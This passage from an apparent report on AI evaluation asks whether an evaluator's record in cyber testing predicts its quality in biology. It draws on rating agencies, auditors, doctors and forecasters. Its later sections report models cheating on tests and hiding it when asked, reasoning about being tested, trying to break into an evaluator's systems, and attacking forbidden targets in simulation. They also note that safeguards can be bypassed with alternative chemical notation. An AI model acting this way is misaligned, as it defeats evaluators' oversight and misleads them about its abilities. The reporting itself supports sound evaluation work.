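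*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI models, with models in place of evaluators and benchmarks in place of domains. It projects that rankings of models across different kinds of work have a reliability of about 0.44 if all the test tasks come from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks comes from nine. These figures describe models, so they can't supply A and G for evaluators. The projection also assumes that adding a benchmark costs nothing, but an evaluator that adds biology may need virologists and a laboratory.

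Hardy and colleagues also advise re-estimating reliability whenever the set of competitors changes, because the variances describe the group rather than any one member. This advice applies well to AI evaluators. If a government is choosing between an established evaluator and a team that has never tested a model, A is probably large, and the established evaluator's record deserves a lot of weight even in an unfamiliar domain. Among six serious organisations that all use sound statistics, A may be small. Ballantyne's historians fit this pattern, since historians of any kind had a clear advantage over high school students.

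### Neighbouring domains and selected records

The simple model unrealistically treats all domains as equally distant from each other. Psychologists distinguish near from far transfer, and Ballantyne reports that knowledge tends to be less useful the further the new setting is from the one where people learned it. Testing an AI model on attacks against industrial control systems is presumably closer to testing it on attacks against office networks than to testing it on virology.

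Splitting the model's domain component can account for similarities between neighbouring domains. Suppose neighbouring domains share 1 of the 3 units of domain variance, and the other 2 are specific to each domain. Forty results in one domain then have a weight of 0.49 in a neighbouring domain and 0.24 in a distant one. The change also lowers the value of some broad records. Ten results in each of four neighbouring domains have a weight of only 0.38 in a distant domain, compared with 0.54 if the four domains were unrelated. It therefore matters who defines the domains, because an evaluator could advertise experience in four domains that are all varieties of network attack.

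Published records are also selective, because an evaluator may leave out embarrassing results and developers can influence what appears. OpenAI, for example, had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. If an exactly average evaluator publishes only the better half of its results, then with S = 4 its published record will be about 1.6 points above its true quality, and publishing more results in the same way won't reduce the error. At a weight of 0.24, readers would rate it about 0.4 points too high in the new domain.

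Selective reporting could also distort estimates of how much results in one domain should raise confidence in another. An evaluator that hides its failures in one domain will probably hide them in others, so its records will look good in all of them. Anyone comparing those records would mistake a habit of concealment for competence across domains, and so give too much weight to results from other domains.

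### Why dishonesty should count for more than a technical error

How much a failure in one domain should lower confidence in another depends on its cause. Suppose an evaluator underestimates a model's cyber abilities because an engineer misconfigured the simulated network. That mistake gives readers little reason to doubt the evaluator's virologists. If its managers knew the result was wrong and published it anyway, readers should also doubt its biology reports, because the same managers approve those. Carelessness is somewhere in between. A firm that never checks its scoring software in cyber tests may not check it in biology either, but its biology team could have better habits.

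Honesty can be modeled as a separate quality with its own variances. Suppose these are the reverse of the earlier ones, with A = 3 and G = 1. A single incident then has a weight of 3/(3 + 1 + 4), or 0.38, in a new domain, three times the weight of a single technical result. The most that one domain could contribute rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

Evidence of dishonesty is also much stronger than evidence of honesty. If one evaluator in ten would hide an unwelcome result, and outsiders catch one in five of those, a clean record lowers the probability that an evaluator is dishonest only from 10 per cent to about 8, whereas a proven case of concealment shows that it is dishonest. A scandal in one domain should therefore greatly reduce trust in an evaluator in every other domain, while a clean record should raise it only slightly.

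This argument does not rest on measurement. Goldman holds that a reason to lie seriously damages a speaker's credibility, but offers no data on whether people who deceive in one field also do so in others. They may not, because dishonesty depends partly on incentives. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. If sponsors' money explains this gap, the bias depends on who is paying. An evaluator might skew its cyber results in favour of a developer that pays it and still report honestly on biology to a government. Readers should therefore ask who is paying in the new domain, even if the evaluator's record elsewhere is spotless.

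The same reasoning suggests that an evaluator's record of good process carries over to other domains better than its record of correct conclusions. Suppose an evaluator finds a mistake in its own cyber test and publishes a correction. The mistake is weak evidence against its cyber team, but the correction is evidence of a habit that would be useful in any domain. The evaluator also needs expertise in each domain, since without virologists even a candid evaluator will publish a poor virology test.

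### What it would take to measure A and G

To estimate the variances, someone would have to give several evaluators the same cases in several domains, with several cases per domain and the right answers known in advance. Brennan recommends this kind of design, in which everyone does everything, with large numbers of each element to make the estimates stable. The variation among an evaluator's own results within a domain gives S. A comes from the covariance between domains, which shows whether the evaluators that beat the average in cyber tests also beat it in biology. G is what remains of the differences between evaluators within a domain after subtracting A and the noise. Data from one domain can't separate A from G, because it shows only their sum. The organiser should also assign the domains, because evaluators would otherwise choose those where they expected to do well.

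The main obstacle to estimating how closely quality in one domain tracks quality in another is the small number of evaluators. If A = 1 and G = 3, the quality of evaluators in any two domains has a correlation of 0.25. Even if the organiser could measure quality perfectly, a study of six evaluators would typically produce a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.70 to 0.88, which rules out little. With fifty evaluators, the interval would still run from about −0.03 to 0.49.

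Extra testing doesn't make up for a shortage of evaluators or domains. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses, but from only six models and four safety benchmarks. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. An organiser could get a larger sample of evaluators by testing individual teams instead of whole organisations, but then the results would describe the teams, and readers would need to know which team had done a given evaluation.

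Until such data exist, we can only try a range of values for the ratio of G to A. If G equals A, a record in one domain can have a weight of at most 0.5 in another, and if G is nine times A, at most 0.1. The Californian science tasks, at 0.38, fall inside that range. I would be surprised if AI evaluators showed either full transfer or none, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

 

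Whatever the values are, the weight applies to an evaluator's lead over its competitors, so it helps us choose between two evaluators but not decide whether either is good enough. Brennan separates these two uses of a score, and the second is more prone to error because it also depends on how hard the tasks are. If every evaluator's biology tests are poor, the best of them may still be useless, and we couldn't tell this from any cyber record.

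Direct evidence from the new domain is also far more informative than a long record elsewhere. With the illustrative values, the variance of an unknown evaluator's quality in biology is 4. Forty cyber results reduce it to 3.76, while a single checked result in biology reduces it to 2. Biology results would have to be about fifteen times as noisy as cyber results for forty cyber results to be as informative as one biology result.

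## Do auditors, rating agencies and experts stay reliable when they change fields?

Without measurements for AI evaluators, the best evidence comes from other professions that have changed fields and had their judgements checked afterwards. Credit rating agencies are the closest match. The companies they judge usually pay them, and in the years before 2007 they relied on a reputation earned from rating one kind of product when they rated a very different kind.

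### From corporate bonds to mortgages

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay it. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the American market. They grade bonds on a scale from AAA down to D, for default. By the 2000s Moody's had been rating corporate bonds for nearly a century.

From the 1980s the agencies also rated "structured finance", securities built from pools of loans. A bank might gather several thousand mortgages and sell claims on the repayments in layers, called tranches. When homeowners default, the owners of the bottom tranche lose money first, and the owners of the top tranche lose nothing until the tranches below are wiped out. The top tranche can therefore be much safer than the mortgages behind it. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is often built the same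 way from tranches of earlier deals. According to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010), issuers typically got AAA ratings for 70 to 85 per cent of a structured deal.

An analyst rating a company's bond studies that company. Rating a tranche also requires estimating how likely the loans are to default together, which hardly matters for a single bond. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 48 million. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a national housing slump, and each loan's risk of default is 25 per cent in a slump and 2.8 per cent otherwise. Each loan still has a 5 per cent chance of default overall, but the top tranche now loses money about one time in twelve.

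Benmelech and Dlugosz think that a mistake of this sort was one of the main causes of the disaster, although they call their evidence anecdotal. The rating agencies used statistical models that did not allow for defaults driven by the whole economy. CDOs were also so similar that an error in one model affected many of them. In the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, nearly 90 per cent of the contents depended on housing, and most of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006.

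In 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured tranches, almost a third of which had been AAA. The average downgrade in 2007 was nearly five notches (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A−). By early 2009 financial institutions had written off about $520 billion, and CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities accounted for 42 per cent of that.

By 2007 the agencies had some experience in structured finance, and their results had looked respectable. Of the structured tranches that Moody's was rating at the start of 2006, it downgraded 1.2 per cent during the year and upgraded 3.5 per cent. The year before had been similar. Even someone who ignored the agencies' corporate record and looked only at structured finance would have found little cause for alarm. But house prices had been rising for most of the period this record covered, so the ratings had not been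 tested in a national slump.

### Did one grade mean the same risk everywhere?

The rating agencies told investors that a grade meant roughly the same thing for every kind of bond. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017), in *Credit ratings across asset classes*, checked this claim against Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. The table gives some of their results, as summarised by the Review of Finance, which published the paper.

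| Type of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Municipal (a sample only) | 0.00% | 0.44 |
| Sovereign | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

Within five years of being rated, an A-rated structured security was about 53 times as likely to default as a corporate bond with the same grade, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*.

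The accuracy ratio measures whether bonds with worse grades defaulted more, and it is zero if the grades are no better than random. The low ratio of 0.16 for structured securities means that Moody's grades were also a poor guide to which of these securities were riskier. Investors could have learned to correct for uniformly generous grades by lowering them a few notches, but a poor ranking has no simple correction.

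Moody's graded municipal and sovereign bonds too harshly, but ranked them about as well as corporate bonds. Judging a city's finances is different work from judging a manufacturer's, so this is some evidence that an evaluator can be competent in more than one field. However, Moody's had decades of practice with all three kinds of bond, so its record is little evidence of how well an evaluator would do in a field new to it.

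The market for structured products boomed just before a historic crash, so their ratings may partly reflect bad luck. But the differences remained after Cornaggia and colleagues controlled for each bond's issue date, size, coupon and maturity. They were largest in 2007–10 but also existed at other times. However, because thousands of tranches failed in the same slump, their ratings were not independent mistakes, and the huge sample contains only one really severe test of the agencies' mortgage models.

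### Why the agencies' reputation did not protect investors

Before the credit crisis, most legal scholars and policymakers expected reputation to keep rating agencies careful. If an agency's ratings proved poor, investors would stop trusting them and the agency would lose business. Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, argues that this cannot work for new products, because an agency has no reputation to lose for rating something it has never rated.

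Hunt uses a simple model to show why a rating agency would rate new products that it can't rate well. In the model, a good rating is worth $1,000 to investors, and a bad one costs them $500 because it steers them into worse investments than they would have chosen alone. Investors think there is a 75 per cent chance that the agency can rate the product well, so it is rational for them to pay up to 0.75 × $1,000 − 0.25 × $500, or $625, for a rating. An agency that knows it can't do the job can still earn up to $625 per rating until investors find out, and less or nothing after that. It would earn nothing by declining, so it issues the ratings.

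In this model investors pay the agency, so the argument doesn't depend on any conflict of interest. It also holds even when results are fully public, because they arrive too late. Its main assumption is that bad work in the new field does not hurt the agency's business in the old one.

The evidence from 2008 mostly supports that assumption. In the second quarter, Moody's revenue from structured finance was 56 per cent lower than a year before, while its revenue from rating investment-grade American companies grew. Official reports on the crisis criticised the structured ratings but not the corporate ones. Hunt finds this reasonable, because people who have watched Moody's rate Johnson & Johnson for most of a century won't trust its corporate ratings much less after learning that it could not rate mortgage CDOs.

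Hunt concedes in a footnote that trust may carry over more easily from an old field to a new one, since an investor who relies on Moody's for Johnson & Johnson will probably prefer it to a newcomer for a new product. Together, these two claims are rather alarming, because an agency's old record helps it win business in the new field, but failing there would put little of its old business at risk.

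Later evidence is less one-sided. Metz (2012), in *The Performance of Corporate Credit Ratings*, writes that the agencies' reputations had suffered considerably and that people sometimes questioned their core competence even outside structured finance. Metz worked for Moody's and was defending its corporate ratings, but a defence would hardly have been necessary if nobody doubted them. However, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, found that references to credit ratings in investment funds' rules kept increasing after 2008, as they had in the decade before. One explanation they suggest is that sophisticated investors never changed their view of ratings in the markets that had escaped major losses.

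An agency might have taken the risk even if it expected some damage to its old business. Moody's earned $172 million from rating structured finance in 1999 and $891 million in 2007, and by 2006 these ratings brought in more than half of its rating revenue.

Hunt's case is weakest in assuming that an agency knows when it lacks expertise. Hunt admits that evidence from inside the agencies is limited. If their analysts believed in the mortgage models, the agencies would have issued the ratings even if they had had a reputation to lose. An agency might also prefer to wait, learn the new field and enter it later with good ratings. Hunt replies that the agency may be unable to learn without entering, and that some products don't find a market until somebody rates them.

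An AI evaluator known for cyberattack testing is in a similar position when a developer offers it a contract for biology. The developer and the public can't easily tell whether it can do the work well, and it may not lose any cyber clients if a poor biology report comes to light years later. Hunt proposes making rating agencies give up their profits from rating new products if the ratings prove to be of low quality, unless they disclosed the low quality at the time. That would be hard to apply to AI evaluators, because events so rarely show whether a finding of "no serious risk" was right. Requiring an evaluator to state that it is new to the field would be much easier.

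### Was it the fees?

Another possible explanation is that the agencies simply sold high ratings, and their unfamiliarity with structured finance hardly mattered. Issuers pay for their own ratings, and structured finance was lucrative. If the agencies did this, the episode shows the danger of such fees but is weak evidence about how honest judges perform in a new field.

Cornaggia and colleagues lean towards this view because the agencies erred in favour of the securities that earned them more. Structured finance, which earned them about 2.5 times as much as corporate bonds in 2005, got the most generous ratings. Municipal bonds earned them the least and got the harshest. They also considered whether some bonds are just harder to assess, so that opinions diverge and issuers can pick the most flattering one. But municipal and sovereign borrowers are especially opaque, since their accounting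 standards vary, and their ratings weren't inflated.

Money and Banking reports more direct evidence from India that money affects ratings. Regulators there made agencies disclose whether they sold other services to the companies they rated. Baghai and Becker compared several agencies' ratings of the same debt. Agencies that had such business with a company rated it 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not, and the gap widened as the fees grew. These clients also defaulted more often than other companies with the same grade, which would not be expected if the agencies had rated them higher because they knew them better.

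Companies also pay for ratings of their ordinary bonds, yet very few of those bonds are AAA. Hunt's explanation is that a handful of banks arranged most structured deals, so an agency had far more to lose by annoying one of them than by annoying a single manufacturer. Issuers could also shop around for the agency that would give the highest rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, which is what shopping would produce. But more than 80 per cent of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping can't explain most of the downgrades.

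Agencies can also be too generous in good faith. Wang and Weitzner (2024) measured agencies' optimism by comparing their forecasts of credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, with the consensus of other forecasters. When agencies grew more optimistic, they issued higher ratings, although their forecasts did not predict later spreads. They also grew more optimistic when the value of their head economists' property rose. So in a housing boom, an agency might have overrated mortgage securities without anyone meaning to please a client.

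The table of default rates doesn't show which explanation is right, because fees and optimism both push grades upward. The poor ranking isn't clear evidence of incompetence either, since inflated grades alone could have caused it. Adding two notches to every rating would normally keep bonds in the correct order, but the scale stops at AAA. More than half of the structured securities that Moody's rated were in that grade, so inflation could have put good and bad securities there together. Cornaggia and colleagues attribute the differences to a mixture of incentives and underlying risks.

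The causes probably reinforced one another. In corporate bonds, many decades of default data limited how generous an analyst could be. Mortgage CDOs had little history against which to check a convenient assumption, and analysts' firms earned fees by making such assumptions. An AI evaluator that a developer pays to work in a new domain has the same incentive and similarly loose standards.

The agencies seem to have learned something from the crisis. Becker, a finance professor, thinks ratings are slightly better than before it, and credits the agencies' loss of reputation and their legal settlements in the United States. S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2020) reports that it downgraded 4.7 per cent of its structured ratings in 2019, compared with an average of 16.4 per cent. That was the lowest rate since 2006, shortly before the crisis, so a low rate may not mean the ratings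 are reliable. The agencies' next field is rating companies' environmental and social conduct, and Becker wonders whether they can learn the details.

### Auditors who leave their industry

Auditors check whether a company's published accounts are accurate, and many audit firms specialise in particular industries. Researchers usually call a firm a specialist if it has a large share of the audits in an industry. Specialists' clients tend to have better accounts, but that may be because specialists attract clients whose accounts are easier to get right. A big, profitable retailer, for example, has less reason to exaggerate its results than a struggling one.

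In *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, Minutti-Meza (2013) compared clients of specialists with similar clients of non-specialists. A 2010 version of the paper matched the clients on industry, size and performance. After matching, the usual measures of audit quality showed no difference between the two groups. The result also held for companies that had switched auditors, and there was no consistent sign that specialists charged more.

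Knowing an industry may still help an auditor. Minutti-Meza concludes that market share is an unreliable sign of audit quality, and that the standard methods can't fully separate an auditor's skill from its clients' characteristics. Some researchers also criticize matching. An earlier study used it to suggest that even the largest audit firms seem better because of their clients, but *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?* (2017) disputes that result.

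*Can Auditor Expertise Contribute to Positive Contagion* (2020), a working paper, addresses transfer more directly than the other auditing studies described here. It examines whether auditors who specialise in one industry do better work in another. Company accounts contain many estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Managers can skew these to make profits look better, and a good auditor limits this. Specialists working outside their own industry limited it more than auditors who had no specialism.

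The advantage shrank the longer auditors stayed with a client, because the weaker ones improved. So expertise from elsewhere seems to have been most useful before the auditor had much direct experience with the company. If AI evaluation works the same way, an evaluator's cybersecurity record should count most for its first biology report and less for each later one.

However, Minutti-Meza's objection applies here too. An audit firm that dominates one industry may have more money, better staff and better-behaved clients in every industry. A buyer can still use the pattern if it comes from good staff, who help all clients, but a new client gains nothing from hiring the specialist if the pattern comes from how its existing clients behave.

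Failures give a clearer picture. Francis and Michas (2013) studied the local offices of audit firms in *The contagion effect of low-quality audits*. When one client of an office had misreported its results, the office's other clients were likely to have to correct their accounts too, for up to five years afterwards. They conclude that some offices have systematic problems and don't fix them quickly.

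Audit reports in China identify the individuals who did the work, so researchers there could study individual auditors as well as whole offices. In *The contagion effect of low-quality audits at the level of individual auditors*, Li, Qi and colleagues found that auditors with a failed audit also did worse work for other clients, both in the same year and in other years. They found little sign of similar problems among colleagues who had no failed audits. The two studies are compatible if a few people are responsible for many of a bad office's audits, but the findings may also differ because the countries do.

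These two results suggest that a failure in one case is evidence about others, and that readers should find out who was responsible. Neither is specifically about changing industries, since an auditor's other clients may be in the same line of business.

### Doctors and the next patient

Even within medicine, doctors who handle one clinical problem well often handle the next one badly. Elstein and colleagues discovered this in the 1970s, and researchers now call it case specificity. The correlation between performance on two cases is often only 0.1 to 0.2. Before this discovery, many researchers had been looking for a general skill of clinical reasoning. Norman reviewed 30 years of this work in *Research in clinical reasoning* and found little evidence that such a skill exists.

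A low correlation has at least two possible explanations. Knowing about heart disease may not help with skin disease, or doctors may be inconsistent even within a single disease. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) separated these explanations in *How specific is case specificity?*, using data from three Medical Council of Canada examinations. The examinations tested 6,342 graduating medical students on about 35 written cases each, with one or more questions per case about key decisions, such as what to ask the patient or how to treat the illness.

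The second explanation fit the data much better. The variance from students doing better on some cases than others was 0.0195, while the variance from their doing better on some individual questions than others was 0.1106, more than five times as large. Questions within cases accounted for about 80 per cent of the error. A student who answered one question about a patient correctly might well get the next one about the same patient wrong, so the apparent failure to transfer knowledge between diseases was mostly inconsistency within each disease.

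Differences in the students' overall ability were the smallest source of variance, which counts against general skill. Under the variance model, the weight that a record in one case could have in another must therefore be less than one half. However, the students had all just completed medical school, so they probably differed less in general ability than a more mixed group would.

The examinations also show that it takes many results to judge someone. Even with about 35 cases each, their reliability was only between 0.54 and 0.58. Few AI evaluators have 35 checked results in any domain. If an evaluator does well in cyber tests and badly in its first biology test, the change of domain may not be the cause, because the evaluator may have been about as likely to do badly on its next cyber test.

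*Understanding context specificity* (2020) describes how a physician can reach different diagnoses for two patients with the same symptoms, findings and disease because something else about the situation differs. Lack of knowledge can't explain the misdiagnosis, since the physician knew enough to diagnose the other patient correctly.

### Forecasters outside their speciality

The best-known comparison of experts inside and outside their fields is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events, some within their speciality and some outside it. The specialists were barely more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Both groups were much more accurate than undergraduates but less accurate than simple statistical rules.

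The outsiders kept up with the specialists partly because the specialists weren't very good. Knowing more about a country was little help in predicting its politics years ahead. The result therefore doesn't prove that judgement carries over almost perfectly. Outsiders would probably have fallen behind in a field where specialist knowledge makes a large difference, as knowledge of virology presumably does when an evaluator designs a laboratory test.

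Stronger evidence of a general skill came from the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. The researchers picked out the most accurate 2 per cent of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters. These people largely kept their lead the following year, when most of it should have vanished if they had only been lucky. Their questions ranged from elections to epidemics, and nobody could have been a specialist in all of those subjects.

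The questions covered different subjects, but they all asked for a probability, the answer usually arrived within months, and the organisers scored everyone by the same rule. A habit such as starting from how often similar events have happened before works as well for predicting a coup as for predicting an exchange rate. But an AI evaluator that moves from cyberattack to biology has to change its tools and experiments as well as its subject.

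### What separated the successes from the failures

| Judges | Did quality carry over? | How alike were the tasks? | When did errors show? | Reason to shade the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies | Badly, from corporate bonds to structured finance | Different models and data | After years, and mostly all at once | Issuers paid, and a few banks dominated |
| Auditors | Probably somewhat; failures spread more clearly than strengths | Similar procedures in every industry | Often only when accounts were corrected | Clients paid |
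| Medical students | Weakly, even between questions on one patient | Same format, different knowledge | At marking | None |
| Tournament forecasters | Largely | Nearly identical | Usually within months | None; accuracy won |

Incentives can't fully explain the pattern, because the medical students had nothing to gain from favouring any answer and their performance was still erratic. If the auditing working paper is right, a paying client doesn't always prevent transfer either. The similarity of the tasks fits the pattern best. Auditors and forecasters could reuse most of their procedures, whereas the rating agencies needed a method for estimating joint defaults that their corporate work had never required. This ranking of causes is a judgement, because there are only four cases and the rating agencies were at a disadvantage on every factor.

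Quick feedback clearly helped the forecasters, but the rating agencies had feedback too. Every year they could see how many mortgage securities had defaulted, and for years few had. However, they had no feedback from bad conditions, the only conditions that could expose the flaw. An AI evaluator's record is similarly untested if it has called ten models biologically harmless and no one has seriously tried to misuse any of them.

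## Which evaluation skills apply in every risk domain?

An AI evaluator that moves from cyberattack risks to biological risks can reuse more of its work in some steps than in others. It can calculate margins of error in almost the same way, but it has to work out what to test almost from scratch.

### The steps of an evaluation

Suppose a cyber evaluator agrees to test whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. The table lists the job's seven steps in order and shows how much of each one general evaluation skill covers.

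| Step | General or domain-specific? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how harm would occur | Domain-specific | Takes knowledge of the attackers and of what usually stops them |
| Choose or build tasks | Mostly domain-specific | A task must resemble a real obstacle, though clear instructions matter everywhere |
| Elicit the model's ability | Mostly general | The model and most of the agent software are the same, but specialist tools differ |
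| Grade | Mixed | A program can check a stolen password, but a virologist has to judge a laboratory plan |
| Compare with people | Mixed | Random assignment works everywhere, but the right participants and conditions differ |
| Estimate uncertainty | General | The formulas don't depend on the subject |
| Argue from score to risk | Mixed | The same logical errors recur, but noticing a missing obstacle takes subject knowledge |

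These labels are based on judgement rather than measurement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) puts even more weight on domain knowledge than they do. The Forum, whose members are AI developers, recommends a cybersecurity specialist for cyber risks and a biologist for biological ones, even when the assessor only re-runs a developer's tests. It calls for deep expertise in both evaluation and the risk domain when the assessor judges whether a test measures the right thing.

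### Elicitation and agent tooling

Cyber tests provide some of the clearest evidence that elicitation matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that this estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models when AISI let them use 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) on each task instead of 2.5 million.

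The low limit stopped models partway through the longest tasks, since work that takes a person longer also takes a model more tokens. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. The limit also made models' improvement look slower than it was, because newer models make better use of a large budget. With 50 million tokens, the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper. AISI and the company Irregular had also found large gains from bigger budgets on separate sets of private cyber tasks, so the effect doesn't depend on one evaluator's methods.

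An evaluator who has learned from cyber tests that results depend on the computing budget will know to try several budgets in biology too, but won't know how much difference to expect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers seven benchmarks and reports that the budgets evaluators typically use hid meaningful ability in mathematics and cyber tasks, but much less in healthcare and software engineering. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. A model can't check a virology procedure that way without a laboratory, so a larger budget may reveal little, and a virologist who asks better questions may reveal more.

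Specialist knowledge also helps testers get past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of writing a chemical compound in an alternative notation.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what a model did during a test, and a score can be badly misleading without it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cyber tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but solved the task without cheating only 26.1 per cent of the time. In the other passes, they had looked up published solutions or read the answers from files in the testing system. Cheating inflated some models' scores up to fivefold.

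Earlier audits found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST, for example, found it in 0.3 per cent of logs from the same benchmark. Part of the gap may come from different models and test conditions, and from counting all logs rather than only the successful ones. The strictest prompt, which threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still got some passes by cheating.

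How an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change the result. METR estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure (its usual rule), 71 hours when it excluded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR concluded that none of these was a robust measurement.

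Evaluators need to read what a model did rather than rely on asking it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that models often did not admit it when asked. AISI therefore combines manual reading with an automated monitor. Transcripts also help evaluators find broken tasks, which lower scores, whereas cheating raises them. AISI once misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it, and failing that task is not evidence that a model is weak.

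Much of the skill of spotting misleading results carries over from one risk domain to another. An evaluator who has caught models looking up answers to a hacking puzzle will recognise when they do the same in a virology quiz. But if a model makes a subtle, honest mistake in a fluent account of a laboratory procedure, an evaluator without training in biology may well mark it correct.

### Tests that the model recognises or has already seen

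Because a model may behave well only during tests, evaluators can search transcripts for remarks about being tested, ask the model to tell tests from ordinary use, or make the scenario more realistic. The first two methods work much the same way in any domain, but the third doesn't, because simulating an AI company convincingly takes different knowledge from simulating a virology laboratory.

These checks often change what a result means without changing the result. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in their simulated AI company, which is reassuring only to the extent that the models would have behaved the same way outside a test. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about its test environment, and warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Without such checks, an evaluator would report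 the lower rate of misbehavior as an improvement.

The test tasks or their solutions may also have been in a model's training data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that almost two thirds of the tasks in HCAST, a collection that METR used to measure the length of tasks models can complete, carry some risk of this. For about a third, the solutions were available in training data. If models had memorised some of these solutions, their scores would overstate their ability, and by different amounts on different tasks.

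An evaluator can keep its tasks private, as AISI and Irregular do, in any domain, but somebody still has to write the new tasks. The consequences of a leak also differ between domains. A model that has memorised the answer to a hacking puzzle may be unable to attack a real network, but one that has memorised how to fix a failed laboratory procedure can pass that knowledge on to a novice. An evaluator who automatically threw out every laboratory question whose answer the model had memorised would therefore underestimate the risk.

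### Statistics for small samples

Realistic tasks are expensive, so evaluators often have few of them. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, which mattered most for comparing the leading models in 2025. If a model passes 7 of 14 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 27 to 73 per cent. Even if a model does nothing dangerous in 100 independent runs, it could still do so up to 3 per cent of the time.

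Repeating the same tasks adds less information than the number of runs suggests. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tasks ten times each. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.8, the 200 runs give only as much information as about 24 independent runs (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.8)). Hierarchical models account for this by estimating the variation between tasks and the variation within them separately. In 2025, AISI published a method of this kind, called HiBayES, and a statistical framework for checking AI models that grade other models.

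METR's middle estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 hours, shows why the calculation matters. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, so the interval around the estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Someone who saw only the 71-hour figure could have mistaken it for a sensible compromise between METR's other two estimates.

These formulas work equally well for cybersecurity and biology evaluations. The hard part in a new domain is knowing which results are independent. Ten questions about growing one virus might all depend on the same fact, and recognizing this requires expertise in virology.

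### Secure infrastructure

Models that can run commands may attack the systems used to test them. When AISI gave a model the unsolvable task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. According to AISI, the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. A model that got in might have found the answers to other tasks.

Good security also makes some measurements possible. In several incidents in 2026, models attacked real organisations while taking cyber tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, so no command reached a real computer. This let AISI safely switch off the filters that normally block such attacks. GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI could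 hardly have obtained this result responsibly on the open internet.

An evaluator can use the same isolated computers for any test that runs entirely in software, but they don't help it run a laboratory study with human novices.

### Honest reporting of limits

Disclosing a test's limits can change how readers interpret its results. Before AISI raised its token budget, it warned that the 2.5-million-token limit and its simple agent software made it underestimate what models could do. It also explained that without the limit, models succeeded too often for it to calculate how long a task they could manage. Readers of that warning would have treated the 2-hour estimate as a minimum, so the later estimate of 14 hours wouldn't have contradicted what they believed.

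Sometimes the limit is on what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this. Without the notice, readers might have assumed that the report's conclusions rested mainly on the published evidence.

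Candour is probably the easiest of these skills to take into a new field, but evaluators can disclose only the limits they know about.

### The case for wide transfer

When an evaluator tests one model in four domains, the same software runs the model each time, and the model tends to go wrong in the same ways. *CheatBench* (2026) tested agents in ten categories of task and found that they often cheated. How much cheating it measured depended on the framing of the task, the tools available to the agent, the grader's behavior and the software that ran the agent. Evaluators have to make these choices in every domain.

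Methods for catching false successes also transfer to some extent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) applied one set of definitions to 3,810 runs that had earned full marks on five benchmarks. It separated passes that a model got by cheating from passes that were undeserved for other reasons, such as a weak grader. However, most of these benchmarks involve software or computer tools, so they test transfer much less broadly than a move to virology would.

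Shared tools improve every evaluator's work, but they also make evaluators more alike in the skills that apply in every domain. Their track records in cybersecurity therefore become less useful for choosing between them in biology.

### A well-run test of the wrong thing

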